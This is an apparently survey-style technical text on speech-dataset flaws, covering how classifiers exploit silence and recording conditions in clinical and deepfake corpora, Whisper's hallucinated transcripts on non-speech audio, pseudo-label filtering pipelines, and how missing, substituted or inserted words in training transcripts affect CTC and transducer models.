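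The silence can instead serve as a warning of flaws in a dataset. *Toward Interpretable Speech Deepfake Detection using Artifact-Specific Experts and Calibrated Detection Scores* (2026) describes a set of small detectors, each for one kind of flaw, and an added detector that receives only the lengths of the pauses. The added detector found very strong evidence of a fake in one type of synthetic speech where the others had found little, which suggests a flaw in the dataset more than an ability to recognize fakes.

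### Alzheimer's detection from silence

The Pitt corpus, the most widely used English corpus for detecting Alzheimer's disease from speech, contains recordings of older people with and without the disease describing a picture. *Clever Hans Effect Found in Automatic Detection of Alzheimer's Disease through Speech* (Liu, Feng and colleagues, 2024) used one recording per person from a set of 255 recordings of 168 patients and 242 recordings of 99 healthy people. The title refers to a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reacting to its trainer's body language.

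After training to predict the diagnosis, the pretrained speech model wav2vec 2.0 was right 97.2% of the time. Its accuracy was only 81.0% on a Mandarin corpus with the same task, and 80.7% and 77.7% on ADReSS and ADReSSo, two denoised and loudness-normalised subsets of Pitt.

To find out why, they trained the model on the participants' speech and tested it on the interviewers'. It predicted the diagnosis of the person being interviewed with 83.1% accuracy, compared with 64.1% in Mandarin. Interviewers may speak differently to patients, but that can't explain why a model trained only on the silent stretches of each recording, joined together, was 98.9% accurate on Pitt. The same method was 57.3% accurate on the Mandarin corpus, 56.7% on ADReSS and 61.3% on ADReSSo.

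When Liu and colleagues reduced the steady background noise in the Pitt recordings and scaled each file to its peak, accuracy on silence fell from 98.9% to 63.1%, and accuracy on the full recordings fell from 97.2% to 82.0%. The same processing barely changed accuracy on the full Mandarin recordings (81.0% to 80.7%), so it doesn't seem to destroy the evidence in the speech. About 15 points of the original accuracy on Pitt therefore probably came from the recording conditions. Liu and colleagues blame background noise but didn't establish which rooms or devices differed.

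Cleaning recordings can also make a model perform worse on other corpora. In *Cleaner Speech, Weaker Generalization*, Sun, Chandra and colleagues (2026) trained models on the original Pitt recordings and on several processed versions, then tested them on the separate Lu corpus. The models trained on processed versions scored better on held-out recordings processed the same way, but the model trained on the originals did best on Lu, with an F1 of 0.745. Applying the same denoiser to both the training and test recordings recovered some of the loss, but not all.

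This seems to conflict with Liu and colleagues' findings, since a model that had learned only Pitt's background noise should fail on other datasets. Both findings can be true if the model learns real signs of the disease along with the noise, and the noise inflates only its score on Pitt. Lu has just 56 recordings, though, so small differences between models' scores on it mean little.

### Noise in the dysarthria corpora

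Dysarthria is a speech disorder caused by weak or poorly controlled muscles. The two main English corpora of dysarthric speech, UA-Speech and TORGO, were meant for training speech recognisers, which benefit from varied recording conditions. Researchers then used the corpora to test programs that detect dysarthria.

Schu, Janbakhshi and Kodrasi (2022), in *On using the UA-Speech and TORGO databases*, estimated each recording's signal-to-noise ratio, which measures how strong the speech is relative to the noise. In UA-Speech, the average was 3.7 dB for healthy speakers and -7.6 dB for speakers with dysarthria. In TORGO, the averages were 2.1 dB and -4.0 dB. The ratios varied widely between recordings within both groups.

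They then used forced alignment to separate speech from non-speech and trained seven classification methods on each part. Each time, they tested on a speaker who wasn't in the training data. The table gives the share of speakers that five of the methods classified correctly:

| Method | UA-Speech, speech | UA-Speech, non-speech | TORGO, speech | TORGO, non-speech |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Broad set of acoustic features | 81.0% | 84.5% | 60.0% | 82.2% |
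| Features of the spectrum's shape | 81.0% | 100.0% | 60.0% | 88.9% |
| Sparsity of the spectrum | 94.0% | 96.4% | 73.3% | 93.3% |
| Neural autoencoder | 98.8% | 100.0% | 71.1% | 100.0% |
| wav2vec 2.0 without further training | 54.8% | 58.3% | 55.6% | 57.8% |

All five did better on the non-speech than on the speech. wav2vec 2.0 was the least sensitive to the recording conditions, but its accuracy was barely above chance on both. A version with further training was slightly better on TORGO's speech (60.0%) than on its non-speech (57.8%).

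There are two reasons for caution. UA-Speech has 28 speakers and TORGO has 14, so one speaker changes the result by several points. An aligner can also misplace the edges of slurred words, which would leave some speech in the "non-speech" part. But this leftover speech would be unlikely to give better results than the speech itself, so the recording conditions remain the more likely explanation.

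Jouaiti and Ma (2026), in *All I Hear is Noise*, extended the test to five clinical corpora. They compared full recordings, silence alone and the first second, which contained no speech in 85% of TORGO's files. With wav2vec 2.0, F1 on TORGO was 0.90 from silence and 0.87 from full recordings. UCLASS, a corpus of people who stutter, has no healthy speakers, so they instead predicted where each recording was made, with an F1 of 0.89 from silence alone.

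The evidence from the other corpora is weaker. On DAIC-WOZ, a depression corpus, silence gave an F1 of 0.74, the same as the full recordings. But 76% of its participants aren't depressed, so always answering "not depressed" would score about 0.66. On two Parkinson's corpora, silence did worse than the full recordings, by 0.10 on Neurovoz and 0.28 on MDVR-KCL. Neurovoz's creators recorded everyone in the same conditions with the same equipment, which may have contributed to the gap there. The team tested on a fifth of the speakers, which for TORGO was only three people.

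The TORGO classifier relied most on loudness features. After RMS normalisation, it relied on features of vowel and spectrum shape instead, and its F1 was still 0.83. This suggests that loudness wasn't the only useful cue, but it doesn't show that the remaining cues come from the disorder.

### Does more varied training data solve this?

A speech recogniser trained on audio in many formats can largely handle the differences between them. In *Toward domain-invariant speech recognition via large scale training*, Narayanan, Misra and colleagues (2018) trained a single recogniser at Google on 162,000 hours of voice searches, dictation, calls and YouTube videos. During training, their software randomly reduced half of the clips to an 8 kHz sample rate and compressed clips with a randomly chosen codec and bit rate. The single model did about as well as models specialised for one kind of recording.

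In a smaller experiment by the same team, compressing voice searches to MP3 at 23 kilobits a second raised the recogniser's WER from 10.5% to 13.6% when it was trained without simulated compression, and from 10.0% to 10.6% when it was trained with it. That training also helped with Opus and a Bluetooth codec, which weren't in the training mix. Zolkepli likewise found that training an aligner on simulated telephone audio helped with two telephone codecs he had left out of the training.

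A large training set alone is a less reliable protection. Whisper's 680,000 hours of training data include many noisy recordings, yet in Chondhekar and colleagues' test, denoising the audio raised Whisper's error rate by up to 34.9 points. A model can be robust to noise and still do badly on audio from a denoiser that wasn't used on its training data. Fake-speech detectors can also do badly on unfamiliar audio. The equal error rate of the detector in *SONAR* (2025) rises from about 6% to about 50% as the sampling rate of the test clips falls from 16 to 4 kHz, though further training on audio with the same bandwidth as the test clips restores most of the detector's accuracy.

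More data doesn't help when the format correlates with the label. If every fake clip in a corpus starts without silence, adding more such clips makes the missing silence an even more reliable cue. Pretraining on large amounts of speech doesn't prevent this either, because some of the models that picked up the traces in Pitt and ASVspoof were pretrained. Google's method worked because its software chose the sampling rate and codec at random, regardless of what the speaker said. To get the same independence for a classifier, developers would have to apply the same random mix of codecs, levels and trimming to every class. Even that can't hide a difference in the original recordings that survives the processing, such as a hum in the room where only the patients were recorded.

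## Transcripts written by other models

A developer with recordings but no usable text can have a speech recogniser, called the teacher, transcribe them and then train another model, called the student, on the transcripts. These transcripts, known as pseudo-labels, avoid some of the problems of subtitles and parliamentary records because they come from the audio itself, but they also contain the teacher's errors, which become training labels for the student.

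### Where the hours come from

*Canary-1B-v2 & Parakeet-TDT-0.6B-v3* (Sekoyan, Koluguri and colleagues, 2025) describes two NVIDIA recognisers for 25 European languages. Canary's training data comes to 1.7 million hours, counting a recording again when it is also used as a translation example. Speech recognition accounts for about 660,000 of those hours. People labelled only 13% of the total. Most of the rest comes from Granary, a collection of 643,000 hours labelled by other models (Koluguri, Sekoyan and colleagues, 2025, *Granary*). Transcribing Granary by hand would cost about $32 million at the rate Galvez and colleagues estimated.

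Web captions are the other large source. YODAS, one of the collections that went into Granary, has over 500,000 hours of captioned YouTube audio. Koluguri and colleagues found that the captions were often unreliable and that many recordings had the wrong language label. Cutting up the audio with a recogniser's text consistently worked better than using the captions, so they used the recogniser's text for the whole corpus.

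Smaller languages often have little other data. Parliamentary recordings from VoxPopuli make up over 95% of the recognition data for most of Canary's languages. Sekoyan and colleagues wanted more everyday speech, but dropping VoxPopuli would have removed 15 of the 25 languages.

### Distil-Whisper checks the teacher against existing transcripts

Gandhi, von Platen and Rush (2023), in *Distil-Whisper*, used pseudo-labels to make a smaller and faster version of Whisper:

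1. They combined nine public corpora, 21,170 hours in all, which already had transcripts. More than half of the hours came from The People's Speech.
2. Whisper large-v2 transcribed every clip.
3. A program normalised both transcripts and calculated the WER of Whisper's text, with the existing transcript as the reference. It discarded the clip if the WER was above 10%.
4. The team built the student from Whisper's own parts. They copied the whole encoder and kept it fixed, but took only the first and last of the decoder's 32 layers.
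5. They trained the student on Whisper's text and on the probabilities that Whisper gave to the alternatives at each step.

They replaced the existing transcripts because the nine corpora follow different conventions, while Whisper's text has one consistent format.

To choose the cut-off, they trained a series of students briefly, each with a different limit, and averaged the WER over 14 validation sets:

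| WER limit | Data discarded | Student's average WER |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | 13.4% |
| 80% | 6.2% | 12.1% |
| 20% | 24.2% | 11.7% |
| 10% | 45.4% | 11.4% |
| 5% | 60.3% | 11.4% |

Removing the worst 6% of the data gave about two thirds of the total improvement. These are clips where Whisper's text and the existing transcript have almost nothing in common, so at least one of the two texts must be badly wrong.

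A filter based on the word error rate (WER) between Whisper's transcript and the existing one can't show which transcript is wrong. If the existing transcript of a clip has 12 words and Whisper adds an invented "thanks for watching", the three insertions give a WER of 25%, and the filter rightly discards the clip. But if a speaker says "thank you, Mr President, I will be brief" and the VoxPopuli transcript omits the "thank you", a perfect transcript from Whisper has two insertions against six reference words. Its WER is 33%, so the filter discards a correct label.

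### Granary filters without a reference

Koluguri and colleagues had no transcripts they trusted, so their filters look for signs of trouble in the recogniser's output:

1. They converted the audio to a single channel at 16 kHz and cut it into clips of at most 40 seconds, mostly using Whisper's timestamps. These were poor at placing words but good at separating speech from other sound.
2. Whisper large-v3 processed each clip twice, first to identify the language and then to transcribe it in that language. A voice activity detector (VAD) limited the transcription to stretches with speech, plus 0.4 seconds of padding.
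3. They discarded clips whose detected language didn't match the label.
4. They discarded clips with repeated runs of words, implausibly long words, or a phrase from a list of common hallucinations in that language. A French example credits the subtitles to Radio-Canada.
5. They discarded clips with too many or too few characters for their length, and clips with characters outside an approved set.
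6. Qwen 2.5-7B, a language model, restored punctuation and capitals. If its version differed from Whisper's by more than 5% of characters, they kept Whisper's.

Processing reduced about 1.06 million hours of audio to 643,000. It kept 48% of one of the YouTube collections and 75% of MOSEL, which consists of VoxPopuli and audiobooks.

MOSEL already had Whisper transcripts, but some stopped early. In one example, the old transcript ends when a speaker thanks the audience, while the new one also includes the chair closing the debate. Padding the detected speech made these early endings rarer.

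To test the pipeline, the team trained the same model on 14,000 hours of English VoxPopuli from Granary and on 23,500 hours from a filtered version of MOSEL. On the Open ASR Leaderboard's test sets, the average WER was 12.57% with Granary and 12.68% with MOSEL. On FLEURS, it was 13.93% with Granary and 15.77% with MOSEL. The smaller Granary set did at least as well on most tests, but both sets had been filtered for hallucinations, so the comparison doesn't show how much that filtering contributes.

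The phrase list includes "Thank you very much", which members of parliament often say, so matching the text alone can't distinguish a real thank-you from an invented one.

### What Whisper writes when nobody speaks

Whisper's decoder works partly like a language model, so it often outputs a likely sentence even when the audio contains little or no speech. Barański, Jasiński and colleagues ran Whisper large-v3 on 301,317 files of noise, silence and everyday sounds, and it output words or numbers for 40.3% of them (*Investigation of Whisper ASR Hallucinations Induced by Non-Speech Audio*, 2025).

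Whisper's hallucinations are repetitive. "Thank you" made up 25% of them and "thanks for watching" another 10%. Others were subtitle credits. Barański and colleagues think Whisper learned these phrases from video captions. When captions show a closing credit or sign-off over music, the text has no matching speech. If the pipeline keeps that text, the model learns to write words when nobody is talking.

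Clip length also affected how often Whisper wrote text for the sounds. When 200 of them were cut or joined to set lengths, it did so for 52% of the one-second clips, 12% of the ten-second clips and 62% of the 30-second clips.

Running a voice activity detector (VAD) before transcription prevents many of these errors. On short read sentences with other sounds added before or after them, Whisper's WER was 104.8%. It fell to 8.0% when the Silero VAD removed the non-speech parts first. Deleting loops and common invented phrases from the output as well lowered it to 6.5%.

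*How to Reduce Whisper Hallucination* (Zolkepli, 2026) tested five models on audio with and without speech. The audio without speech was 42 clips of room tone (the faint background noise of a quiet room), 600 of music and 1,168 of other sounds, for which a model should write nothing. Speech synthesisers produced the rest by saying phrases that Whisper tends to invent, in 83 languages, and here a model should write the phrase. Two of the models are versions of Whisper that Mesolitica, a Malaysian developer, trained further on Malay. Their training data included non-speech audio.

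| Model | Words on room tone | Words on music | Words on other sounds | Spoken phrases recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whisper large-v2 | 85.7% | 98.7% | 98.8% | 63.6% |
| Whisper large-v3 | 61.9% | 97.0% | 89.9% | 69.8% |
| Whisper large-v3 turbo | 59.5% | 96.7% | 80.7% | 68.0% |
| Malaysian, from large-v2 | 35.7% | 69.7% | 76.0% | 31.3% |
| Malaysian, from turbo | 16.7% | 31.0% | 9.3% | 41.1% |

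Whisper large-v3 wrote words for 26 of the 42 clips of room tone. It wrote only punctuation for the other 16, so counting any output would give a rate of 100%. Published rates for the same model differ partly depending on what is counted as output. Each clip changes the rate by 2.4 percentage points, so the small gap between large-v3 and turbo in the room tone column isn't meaningful. The music may include some singing.

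### Why the failures are missing from training data

Zolkepli argues that the usual pipelines don't teach the student to avoid this fault. A hallucination filter deletes the clips where the teacher invented text, so the student never trains on those clips with the correct, empty transcript. Most speech corpora have few clips without speech to begin with, because developers cut the recordings to the parts with speech.

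He measured how often Whisper large-v3 hallucinates by running it on 8,000 clips from each of seven corpora. To avoid counting ordinary recognition errors, he counted a hallucination only if Whisper repeated the same token at least six times in a row or wrote words where a voice activity detector found no speech. He found hallucinations in 33 GigaSpeech clips (0.41%), four VoxPopuli clips and one clip from the clean part of The People's Speech. AMI, which has distant microphones and natural pauses, had 235 (2.94%). AudioSet, a collection of YouTube clips labelled by the sounds in them, had 4,376 (54.70%).

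Zolkepli attributes the gap between GigaSpeech and AudioSet to segmentation, since much of GigaSpeech, like AudioSet, comes from YouTube. But AudioSet was collected for its sounds, so it would contain more music and noise than a speech corpus however it was segmented. The figures support his narrower point that a corpus segmented to keep only speech contains almost no clips whose correct transcript is empty.

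### Training on silence alone

The obvious remedy is to add audio without speech and give it an empty transcript. Sekoyan and colleagues added 36,000 hours of such audio to Canary's training data, taken from clips that Granary's filters had removed. Vesterbacka and colleagues added 100 hours when they retrained Whisper on Swedish. Neither team published a comparison with a model trained without these clips.

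Results from Mesolitica's turbo model suggest that the remedy works but makes the model miss more speech. The model wrote words on 9.3% of the clips of other sounds, compared with 80.7% for the turbo model it started from. But it recovered only 41.1% of the spoken phrases, against 68.0% for the original turbo and 69.8% for large-v3. It also wrote nothing for 58% of clips in which a word or phrase was repeated several times.

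According to Zolkepli, the model learned to write less in general, without learning to detect speech. If most training examples have an empty transcript, a model can lower its loss by becoming more likely to end every transcript early. It then drops a short spoken "thank you" along with the invented ones. But Mesolitica's models also specialised in Malay, and the test phrases were in 83 languages, so the specialisation probably explains some of the lost phrases.

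His own experiment separates the two causes better. He trained copies of Whisper large-v3 on 36,183 clips, of which 77% had an empty transcript and the rest were mostly Malay speech. He tried 33 training set-ups, which differed in how much of the model they changed and how fast. In 30 of them, the WER on LibriSpeech stayed at 4% or below, close to the original model's 3.5%. Those 30 models still wrote words on 80 to 98% of real clips without speech, and recovered only 54 to 60% of the spoken phrases. The model that wrote words on the fewest non-speech clips, 7.1%, recovered 29.2% of the phrases and had a WER of 11.3% on LibriSpeech.

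The same trade-off appears in work that doesn't retrain the model. Abbasihafshejani and Jadliwala (2026), in *Reducing Hallucinated Transcripts in Whisper via Hallucination Space Projection*, altered Whisper's internal values while it ran to make it reject non-speech more often. With its standard no-speech filter, large-v3 produced text for 44.25% of a set of environmental sounds. Applying the change to every clip cut this to 1.5%, but Whisper then rejected 9.7% of the LibriSpeech development clips as silence. When they applied the change only to clips that Whisper flagged as possibly containing no speech, Whisper produced text for 8.4% of the sounds and rejected 1.9% of the speech clips.

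### Adding spoken versions of the same phrases

Zolkepli proposes training the model on audio without speech, paired with an empty transcript, and on recordings where a voice really says a phrase that models invent, such as "thank you for watching", paired with that text.

He merged four public lists, including the lists that NVIDIA uses to filter Granary, into 40,891 phrases in 100 languages. Most appeared only once and were fragments of bad transcripts, so he kept the 3,882 that appeared at least twice. He then used speech synthesisers to read them aloud. One system used practically the same voice throughout 33 of its languages, so he added clips in other voices for 26 of them. He kept a clip only if Whisper could recognise the phrase, with a looser limit for languages that Whisper transcribes badly. This left 29,112 clips, 22,845 of them for training.

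He repeated all 33 set-ups with these clips added, which lowered the share of empty transcripts from 77% to 47%. The spoken phrases reduced the words written on non-speech clips in 31 of the 33 pairs and raised the share of phrases recovered in 32. The median changes were a fall of 11.8 points and a rise of 18.6 points, respectively. The non-speech clips here are 4,421 real recordings in which a VAD found no speech. The table gives the original model and three of the pairs.

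| Model | Words on non-speech clips | Phrases recovered | WER, LibriSpeech | CER, FLEURS (58 languages) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original large-v3 | 99.9% | 69.8% | 3.5% | 30.5% |
| Set-up A, without spoken phrases | 97.9% | 58.5% | 3.6% | 53.7% |
| Set-up A, with them | 61.1% | 81.0% | 3.5% | 38.5% |
| Set-up B, without spoken phrases | 15.0% | 51.1% | 4.1% | 68.0% |
| Set-up B, with them | 47.8% | 82.7% | 4.1% | 39.8% |
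| Set-up C, without spoken phrases | 7.1% | 29.2% | 11.3% | 83.9% |
| Set-up C, with them | 24.1% | 81.6% | 4.7% | 46.4% |

Zolkepli picks set-up B with the spoken phrases as the best model. It wrote words on one of the 42 clips of room tone, down from 26. Its WER on LibriSpeech is just above the 4% limit he sets elsewhere for models worth releasing. Among the models within that limit, set-up A with the phrases wrote words on the fewest non-speech clips, but that was still 61.1% of them. He collected these clips largely by looking for recordings on which Whisper failed, so the original's 99.9% isn't a typical failure rate.

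Every model did worse than the original on FLEURS, though the spoken phrases made the drop smaller. The training data leaned towards Malay and the runs were short, so longer training on a broader mix might help. The LibriSpeech scores showed almost no sign of the problem.

The training loss was also misleading. Among the 60 runs that used small added matrices to change only part of the model, the median final loss was 0.322 without the spoken phrases and 0.621 with them. Empty transcripts are easy to predict, so having more of them in the training set lowers the loss even if the resulting model is worse.

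The experiment doesn't show that the phrases themselves made the difference. Adding 22,845 clips of any speech would also have lowered the share of empty transcripts, and Zolkepli didn't test a mix with the same number of ordinary sentences. He regards the lower share as part of how the method works. The clips in the recovery test also come from the same synthesisers as the training clips, so, as he acknowledges, a model may partly have learned how the synthesisers sound.

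### Do students inherit the fault?

Zolkepli calls Whisper "the teacher" and argues that its tendency to produce text for silent audio spreads to Distil-Whisper, Canary and other models trained on its transcripts. He didn't run any of those models. The two Malaysian models he tested started from Whisper's weights, so they would have this tendency whatever labels they were trained on.

Errors that stay in the labels do carry over to the student model. *Pseudo2Real* (2025) gives two examples. In one, the teacher transcribed an accented "said" as "side", and the student made the same mistake on a test recording. In the other, the teacher wrote "full stop" at the end of a sentence where nobody had said it, and the student did so too. These are selected cases, so they don't show how often this happens. They also don't test Zolkepli's claim, which is about errors that a filter has already removed.

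Distil-Whisper is a closer test, because its team removed the clips on which Whisper disagreed most with the existing transcripts. Gandhi and colleagues compared the student with its teacher on four sets of long recordings, such as company earnings calls and podcasts:

| Model | Repeated five-word sequences | Insertions | Substitutions | WER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whisper large-v2 | 23,792 | 3.3% | 3.9% | 11.7% |
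| Distil-Whisper large-v2 | 18,503 | 2.1% | 5.3% | 11.6% |

The student repeated itself less and inserted fewer words than its teacher, the opposite of what one would expect if it had inherited all of the teacher's errors. It misheard more words, perhaps because its decoder is much smaller. Repetitions and insertions are only rough measures of hallucination, because speakers repeat themselves and reference transcripts leave out words they said. The filter may have reduced both, but so may the smaller decoder, which has less capacity to continue a sentence on its own.

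WER also doesn't distinguish invented text from misheard words, as *Hallucinations in Neural Automatic Speech Recognition* (2024) points out. *Lost in Transcription, Found in Distribution Shift* (Atwany, Waheed and colleagues, 2025) instead used GPT-4o mini to judge whether each wrong transcript was a hallucination. GPT-4o mini agreed with human judges 60% of the time, and the humans agreed with each other 71% of the time. Across 13 sets of speech, Distil-Whisper large-v2 had a lower hallucination rate than its teacher on six, a higher rate on six and the same rate on one. On AMI's meetings the student's rate was 11.2% and the teacher's was 15.8%, but on air traffic control recordings the student's was 29.6% and the teacher's was 19.6%. So neither model is clearly better on speech, and none of these sets tests silence.

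Canary would be a cleaner test than Distil-Whisper because it didn't start from Whisper's weights, so any behaviour it inherited from Whisper must have come through the labels. Sekoyan and colleagues describe its 36,000 hours of non-speech audio as a defence against hallucinations "potentially inherited" from Whisper. The model still produces text on such audio. NVIDIA's documentation page, *Canary 1B v2*, gives an average of 134.7 characters a minute on 48 hours of MUSAN, a collection used for its music and noise. Speech at a normal pace would produce about 900.

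That figure doesn't show what caused the behaviour. A recogniser trained only on human transcripts of clips trimmed to speech would also have no examples with an empty transcript, and it might output words during silence for that reason alone. To separate the two explanations, someone would have to train the same model once on Whisper's transcripts and once on human transcripts of the same clips, then run both versions on audio without speech.

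## How much wrong transcripts harm a trained model

Developers often accept a noisy corpus because they expect a large amount of data to make up for the errors. They reason that transcription errors are scattered, so the correct text is still by far the most common label for any given sound, and a model will learn it more reliably as it trains on more examples. If that is right, a team should spend its money on more hours of speech rather than on better transcripts.

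Some evidence suggests that a recogniser can tolerate errors in its training transcripts. Microsoft's recogniser for telephone speech made fewer errors than the quick transcripts it learned from. Pavlichenko and colleagues cite an experiment in which Novotney and Callison-Burch paid crowd workers to transcribe about thirty hours of speech. A recogniser trained on many recordings transcribed once did better than one trained on fewer recordings transcribed several times.

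The reasoning works for scattered errors. Suppose the word "it" occurs 1,000 times in a corpus, and transcribers typed 100 different wrong words in 100 of those places. "It" then has 90% of the labels, and each wrong word has 0.1%. Even if half the labels were wrong in this way, "it" would still be by far the most common. The reasoning fails when the wrong labels are the same, as they always are when transcribers leave words out.

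### What a missing word teaches

Suppose a CTC model outputs whole words, and a recording of "send it now" has three frames, one for each word. At each frame, the model gives the right word a probability of 90%, the blank 5%, and each of 500 other words 0.01%. But the transcript is "send now", with "it" missing.

Five paths through the three frames produce the transcript "send now", which leaves out the spoken word "it". The path with a blank in the middle has a probability of 0.9 × 0.05 × 0.9, or 4.05%, and the other four total less than 0.02%. The loss is 3.2, compared with 0.3 if the transcript were correct. Training lowers the loss by moving probability at the middle frame from "it" to the blank, so the model learns to output nothing while someone is speaking.

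If the transcriber had typed "bit" instead, training would make "bit" more likely for that sound. In other clips the wrong word might be "hit" or "sat", so each wrong word would gain only a little probability. But every missing word raises the probability of the same output, the blank.

When speech is clear, the blank becomes more common than the right word only if transcribers omit the word about half the time. When speech is unclear, fewer omissions are enough. Suppose a mumbled sound is "it" in 40% of cases, "at" in 30% and "that" in 30%. If transcribers omit 30% of words, the labels become 28% "it", 21% "at", 21% "that" and 30% blank, so the model's best guess is that nobody spoke. If they instead replace 30% of words at random, "it" is still the most common label at 28%. Collecting more hours of speech lets the model estimate these proportions more precisely, but the blank still makes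 up 30% of the labels when words are omitted.

A transducer, such as the recurrent neural network transducer (RNN-T), has the same weakness. It outputs a blank to move to the next frame, so when the transcript lacks a word, it must learn to output blanks throughout that word. *Investigation of Training Label Error Impact on RNN-T* (Chen, King and Droppo, 2021) gives this explanation for the results of a large simulation at Amazon. Substituted and inserted words affected about 4,000 different outputs in the model, while missing words mainly affected the blank.

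### Simulations with deliberate errors

The Amazon team started with 5,000 hours of requests to the voice assistant Alexa, which people had transcribed. They put errors into copies of the transcripts, at most one per request, and trained a small transducer on each copy. Substitutes sounded similar to the original word, and inserted words were likely to follow the word before them. The table gives the change in WER relative to a model trained on the original transcripts:

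| Words with an error | Missing words | Substituted words | Inserted words |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | +2.6% | −0.8% | −0.3% |
| 2% | +3.6% | +0.7% | +0.4% |
| 6% | +9.2% | +3.1% | +0.4% |

The small improvements at 1% may be chance, though the team suggests that a few errors could keep a model from becoming overconfident. With 6% of words missing from the transcripts, the recogniser left out twice as many words as before but made 15% fewer substitutions and half as many insertions, as the explanation based on the blank predicts.

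The simulation may understate the harm of real omissions. The program never removed the ten most common words, on the assumption that transcribers seldom miss them. But in the telephone transcripts that Microsoft and IBM commissioned, the words transcribers left out most often included "I" and "and".

The team trained models on 5,000 to 80,000 hours of speech, with and without 6% of the words missing from the transcripts. More data improved both sets of models, but the difference between them stayed about the same. In research on image classifiers, by contrast, networks trained at different error levels reached similar results once they had enough data. A larger model didn't solve the problem either. Going from 12 to 20 million parameters helped with every kind of transcript, but going on to 68 million helped only the model trained on the original transcripts.

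The team also tested a perfect filter, which requires knowing where the errors are. Discarding every request with an error left 77% of the data. Compared with keeping the errors, this raised the WER by 6% when they were substitutions and 9% when they were insertions, and made almost no difference when they were missing words. At this error rate, discarding a whole clip because of one wrong word can do more harm than keeping it.

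An older simulation was more reassuring. In 2004, Sundaram and Picone tested recognisers that combined hidden Markov models with Gaussian mixtures, a simple statistical description of each sound. They concluded that these systems were robust because the mixtures learn very little from wrong labels, and found that insertions did the most harm. These recognisers have no blank, and they can often assign the sound of a missing word to a pause, while an extra word takes frames from its neighbours. This may explain why the two simulations disagree.

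Bataev (2025), in *RNN-Transducer-based Losses for Speech Recognition on Noisy Targets*, tested much higher error rates on LibriSpeech. A program removed, replaced or added random words, and a transducer with 114 million parameters trained on the result. The table gives the WER on the harder of LibriSpeech's two test sets:

| Words with an error | Missing words | Substituted words | Inserted words |
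|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.8% | 6.8% | 6.8% |
| 20% | 10.3% | 9.7% | 10.2% |
| 50% | 81.4% | 23.8% | 13.5% |

At 20%, the three kinds of error harm the recogniser about equally. At 50%, missing words make it useless, which is consistent with the blank becoming as common as the right word at that rate. Replacing a fifth of the words with scattered substitutions raised the WER by about two fifths, so these errors don't average out completely.

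The most harmful kind of transcript error depends on the model. Gao, Liao and colleagues (2025), in *WST*, trained models on 100 hours of LibriSpeech with 30% errors of one kind at a time. The transducer's WER rose from 7.1% to 21.7% with missing words but only to 9.5% with inserted ones. The CTC model's rose from 7.8% to 17.2% with missing words, 20.8% with substitutions and 29.8% with insertions. A CTC model has to assign at least one frame to each inserted word, whereas a transducer can output a word without moving to the next frame.

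### LibriCrowd: errors made by people

Transcribers don't make errors at random, so Gao, Sun and colleagues (2023), in *Human Transcription Quality Improvement*, collected real errors. They had 4,433 workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs, transcribe 100 hours of LibriVox audiobooks. The books supply the correct text, so the team could count the errors. The corpus, LibriCrowd, has five transcripts of each recording and cost $6 per hour of speech, compared with about $90 for standard transcription in the United States.

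The raw transcripts had an average error rate of 10.91%. The team reduced this in two steps:

1. A program aligned each new transcript with the audio, and a language model used the result to estimate which words were wrong. Another model predicted the number of errors in the whole transcript, partly from the worker's record and from how well the five workers agreed. If a transcript looked bad, the system rejected it and gave the recording to someone else. This lowered the error rate to 8.48%.
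2. A program lined up the transcripts of each recording and chose a word for every position. A word's score was 0.8 times the share of transcripts containing it plus 0.2 times its estimated reliability. This lowered the error rate to 4.94%.

These averages cover LibriSpeech's development and test sets, which make up about 20 of the 100 hours.

The system rejected 5.4% of the transcripts. On average, those transcripts lacked 47% of the words. Some workers said they had clicked the submit button by accident, so the team moved it further from the text box. Most errors in the accepted transcripts were substitutions (5.3% of words), while 1.5% of words were missing and 0.7% were extra.

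To measure the effect on training, the team trained wav2vec 2.0 further on ten hours with each version of the transcripts:

| Training transcripts | Errors in transcripts | WER, clean test set | WER, harder test set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw | 5.97% | 5.53% | 12.01% |
| Relabelled | 5.00% | 5.35% | 11.64% |
| Relabelled and corrected | 2.99% | 5.07% | 11.01% |
| Text of the books | 0% | 4.83% | 10.67% |

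Halving the errors in the transcripts recovered two thirds of the lost accuracy on the clean test set and three quarters on the harder one. The team reports a relative gain of over 10%, but in these runs, which used a language model to help choose the words, the word error rate fell by 8% on both test sets. Without the language model, it fell by 7 to 10%.

They then mixed real transcripts with the text of the books to get error rates from 0 to 10%, and trained wav2vec 2.0 and WavLM on each mixture. The models' WER rose with the error rate of the transcripts. They also trained WavLM on between 1 and 80 hours, with transcript error rates of either 0 or 5%, and the gap between the two remained as the data grew. Eighty hours is too little to show what happens in a corpus of thousands of hours, but Amazon's much larger simulation had the same result.

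### When correcting transcripts made no difference

By contrast, Jiang and colleagues found no significant gain from training on corrected transcripts for speakers with Down syndrome. Their reviewers corrected 352,130 transcripts, or 29% of the corpus of Project Euphonia, Google's programme to improve recognition of disordered speech. The team chose speakers with Down syndrome because they often misread the prompts, so corrections should have been more useful. Only nine people in a pool of 1,000 speakers had enough recordings and reviewed transcripts, and all nine had mild impairments. After training on corrected text, the recogniser improved for some of them and got slightly worse for others.

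This is compatible with the LibriCrowd results because almost all of the Euphonia corrections were to formatting. The share of wrong words was probably close to the 1 or 2% at which substitutions did little or no harm in Amazon's simulation.

Research on handwriting recognition shows a similar pattern. *A Human-in-the-Loop Label Error Detection Framework Applied to Arabic-Script HTR Datasets* (2026) reports a negligible gain from cleaning the training data of two corpora with errors in fewer than 1% of samples. In a third corpus, with errors in 8.5% of samples, cleaning lowered the character error rate from 9.42% to 8.78%.

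### Giving doubtful words less weight

If a team can't correct its transcripts, it can change how the model learns from them. Keren, Zhou and Kalinli (2024), in *Token-Weighted RNN-T for Learning from Flawed Data*, give each piece of a transcript (a token) its own weight in a transducer's loss:

loss = −Σ λ(u) × log P(token u | earlier tokens)

When every weight λ(u) is 1, this is the ordinary loss. To set the weights, an already trained model estimates the probability of each token given the audio and the tokens before it. The program raises each probability to a power and divides it by the average of the results, so the weights average 1. Suppose three tokens have probabilities of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.1, and the power is 2. The squares are 0.81, 0.81 and 0.01, and the weights are about 1.49, 1.49 and 0.02, so the third token has almost no influence on training.

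A word missing from the transcript has no token whose weight could be lowered. But the probability of the next token includes the probabilities of the blanks before it, which are low if someone is speaking. The next token should therefore get a low weight, which also reduces how much the model learns to treat the missing word as silence.

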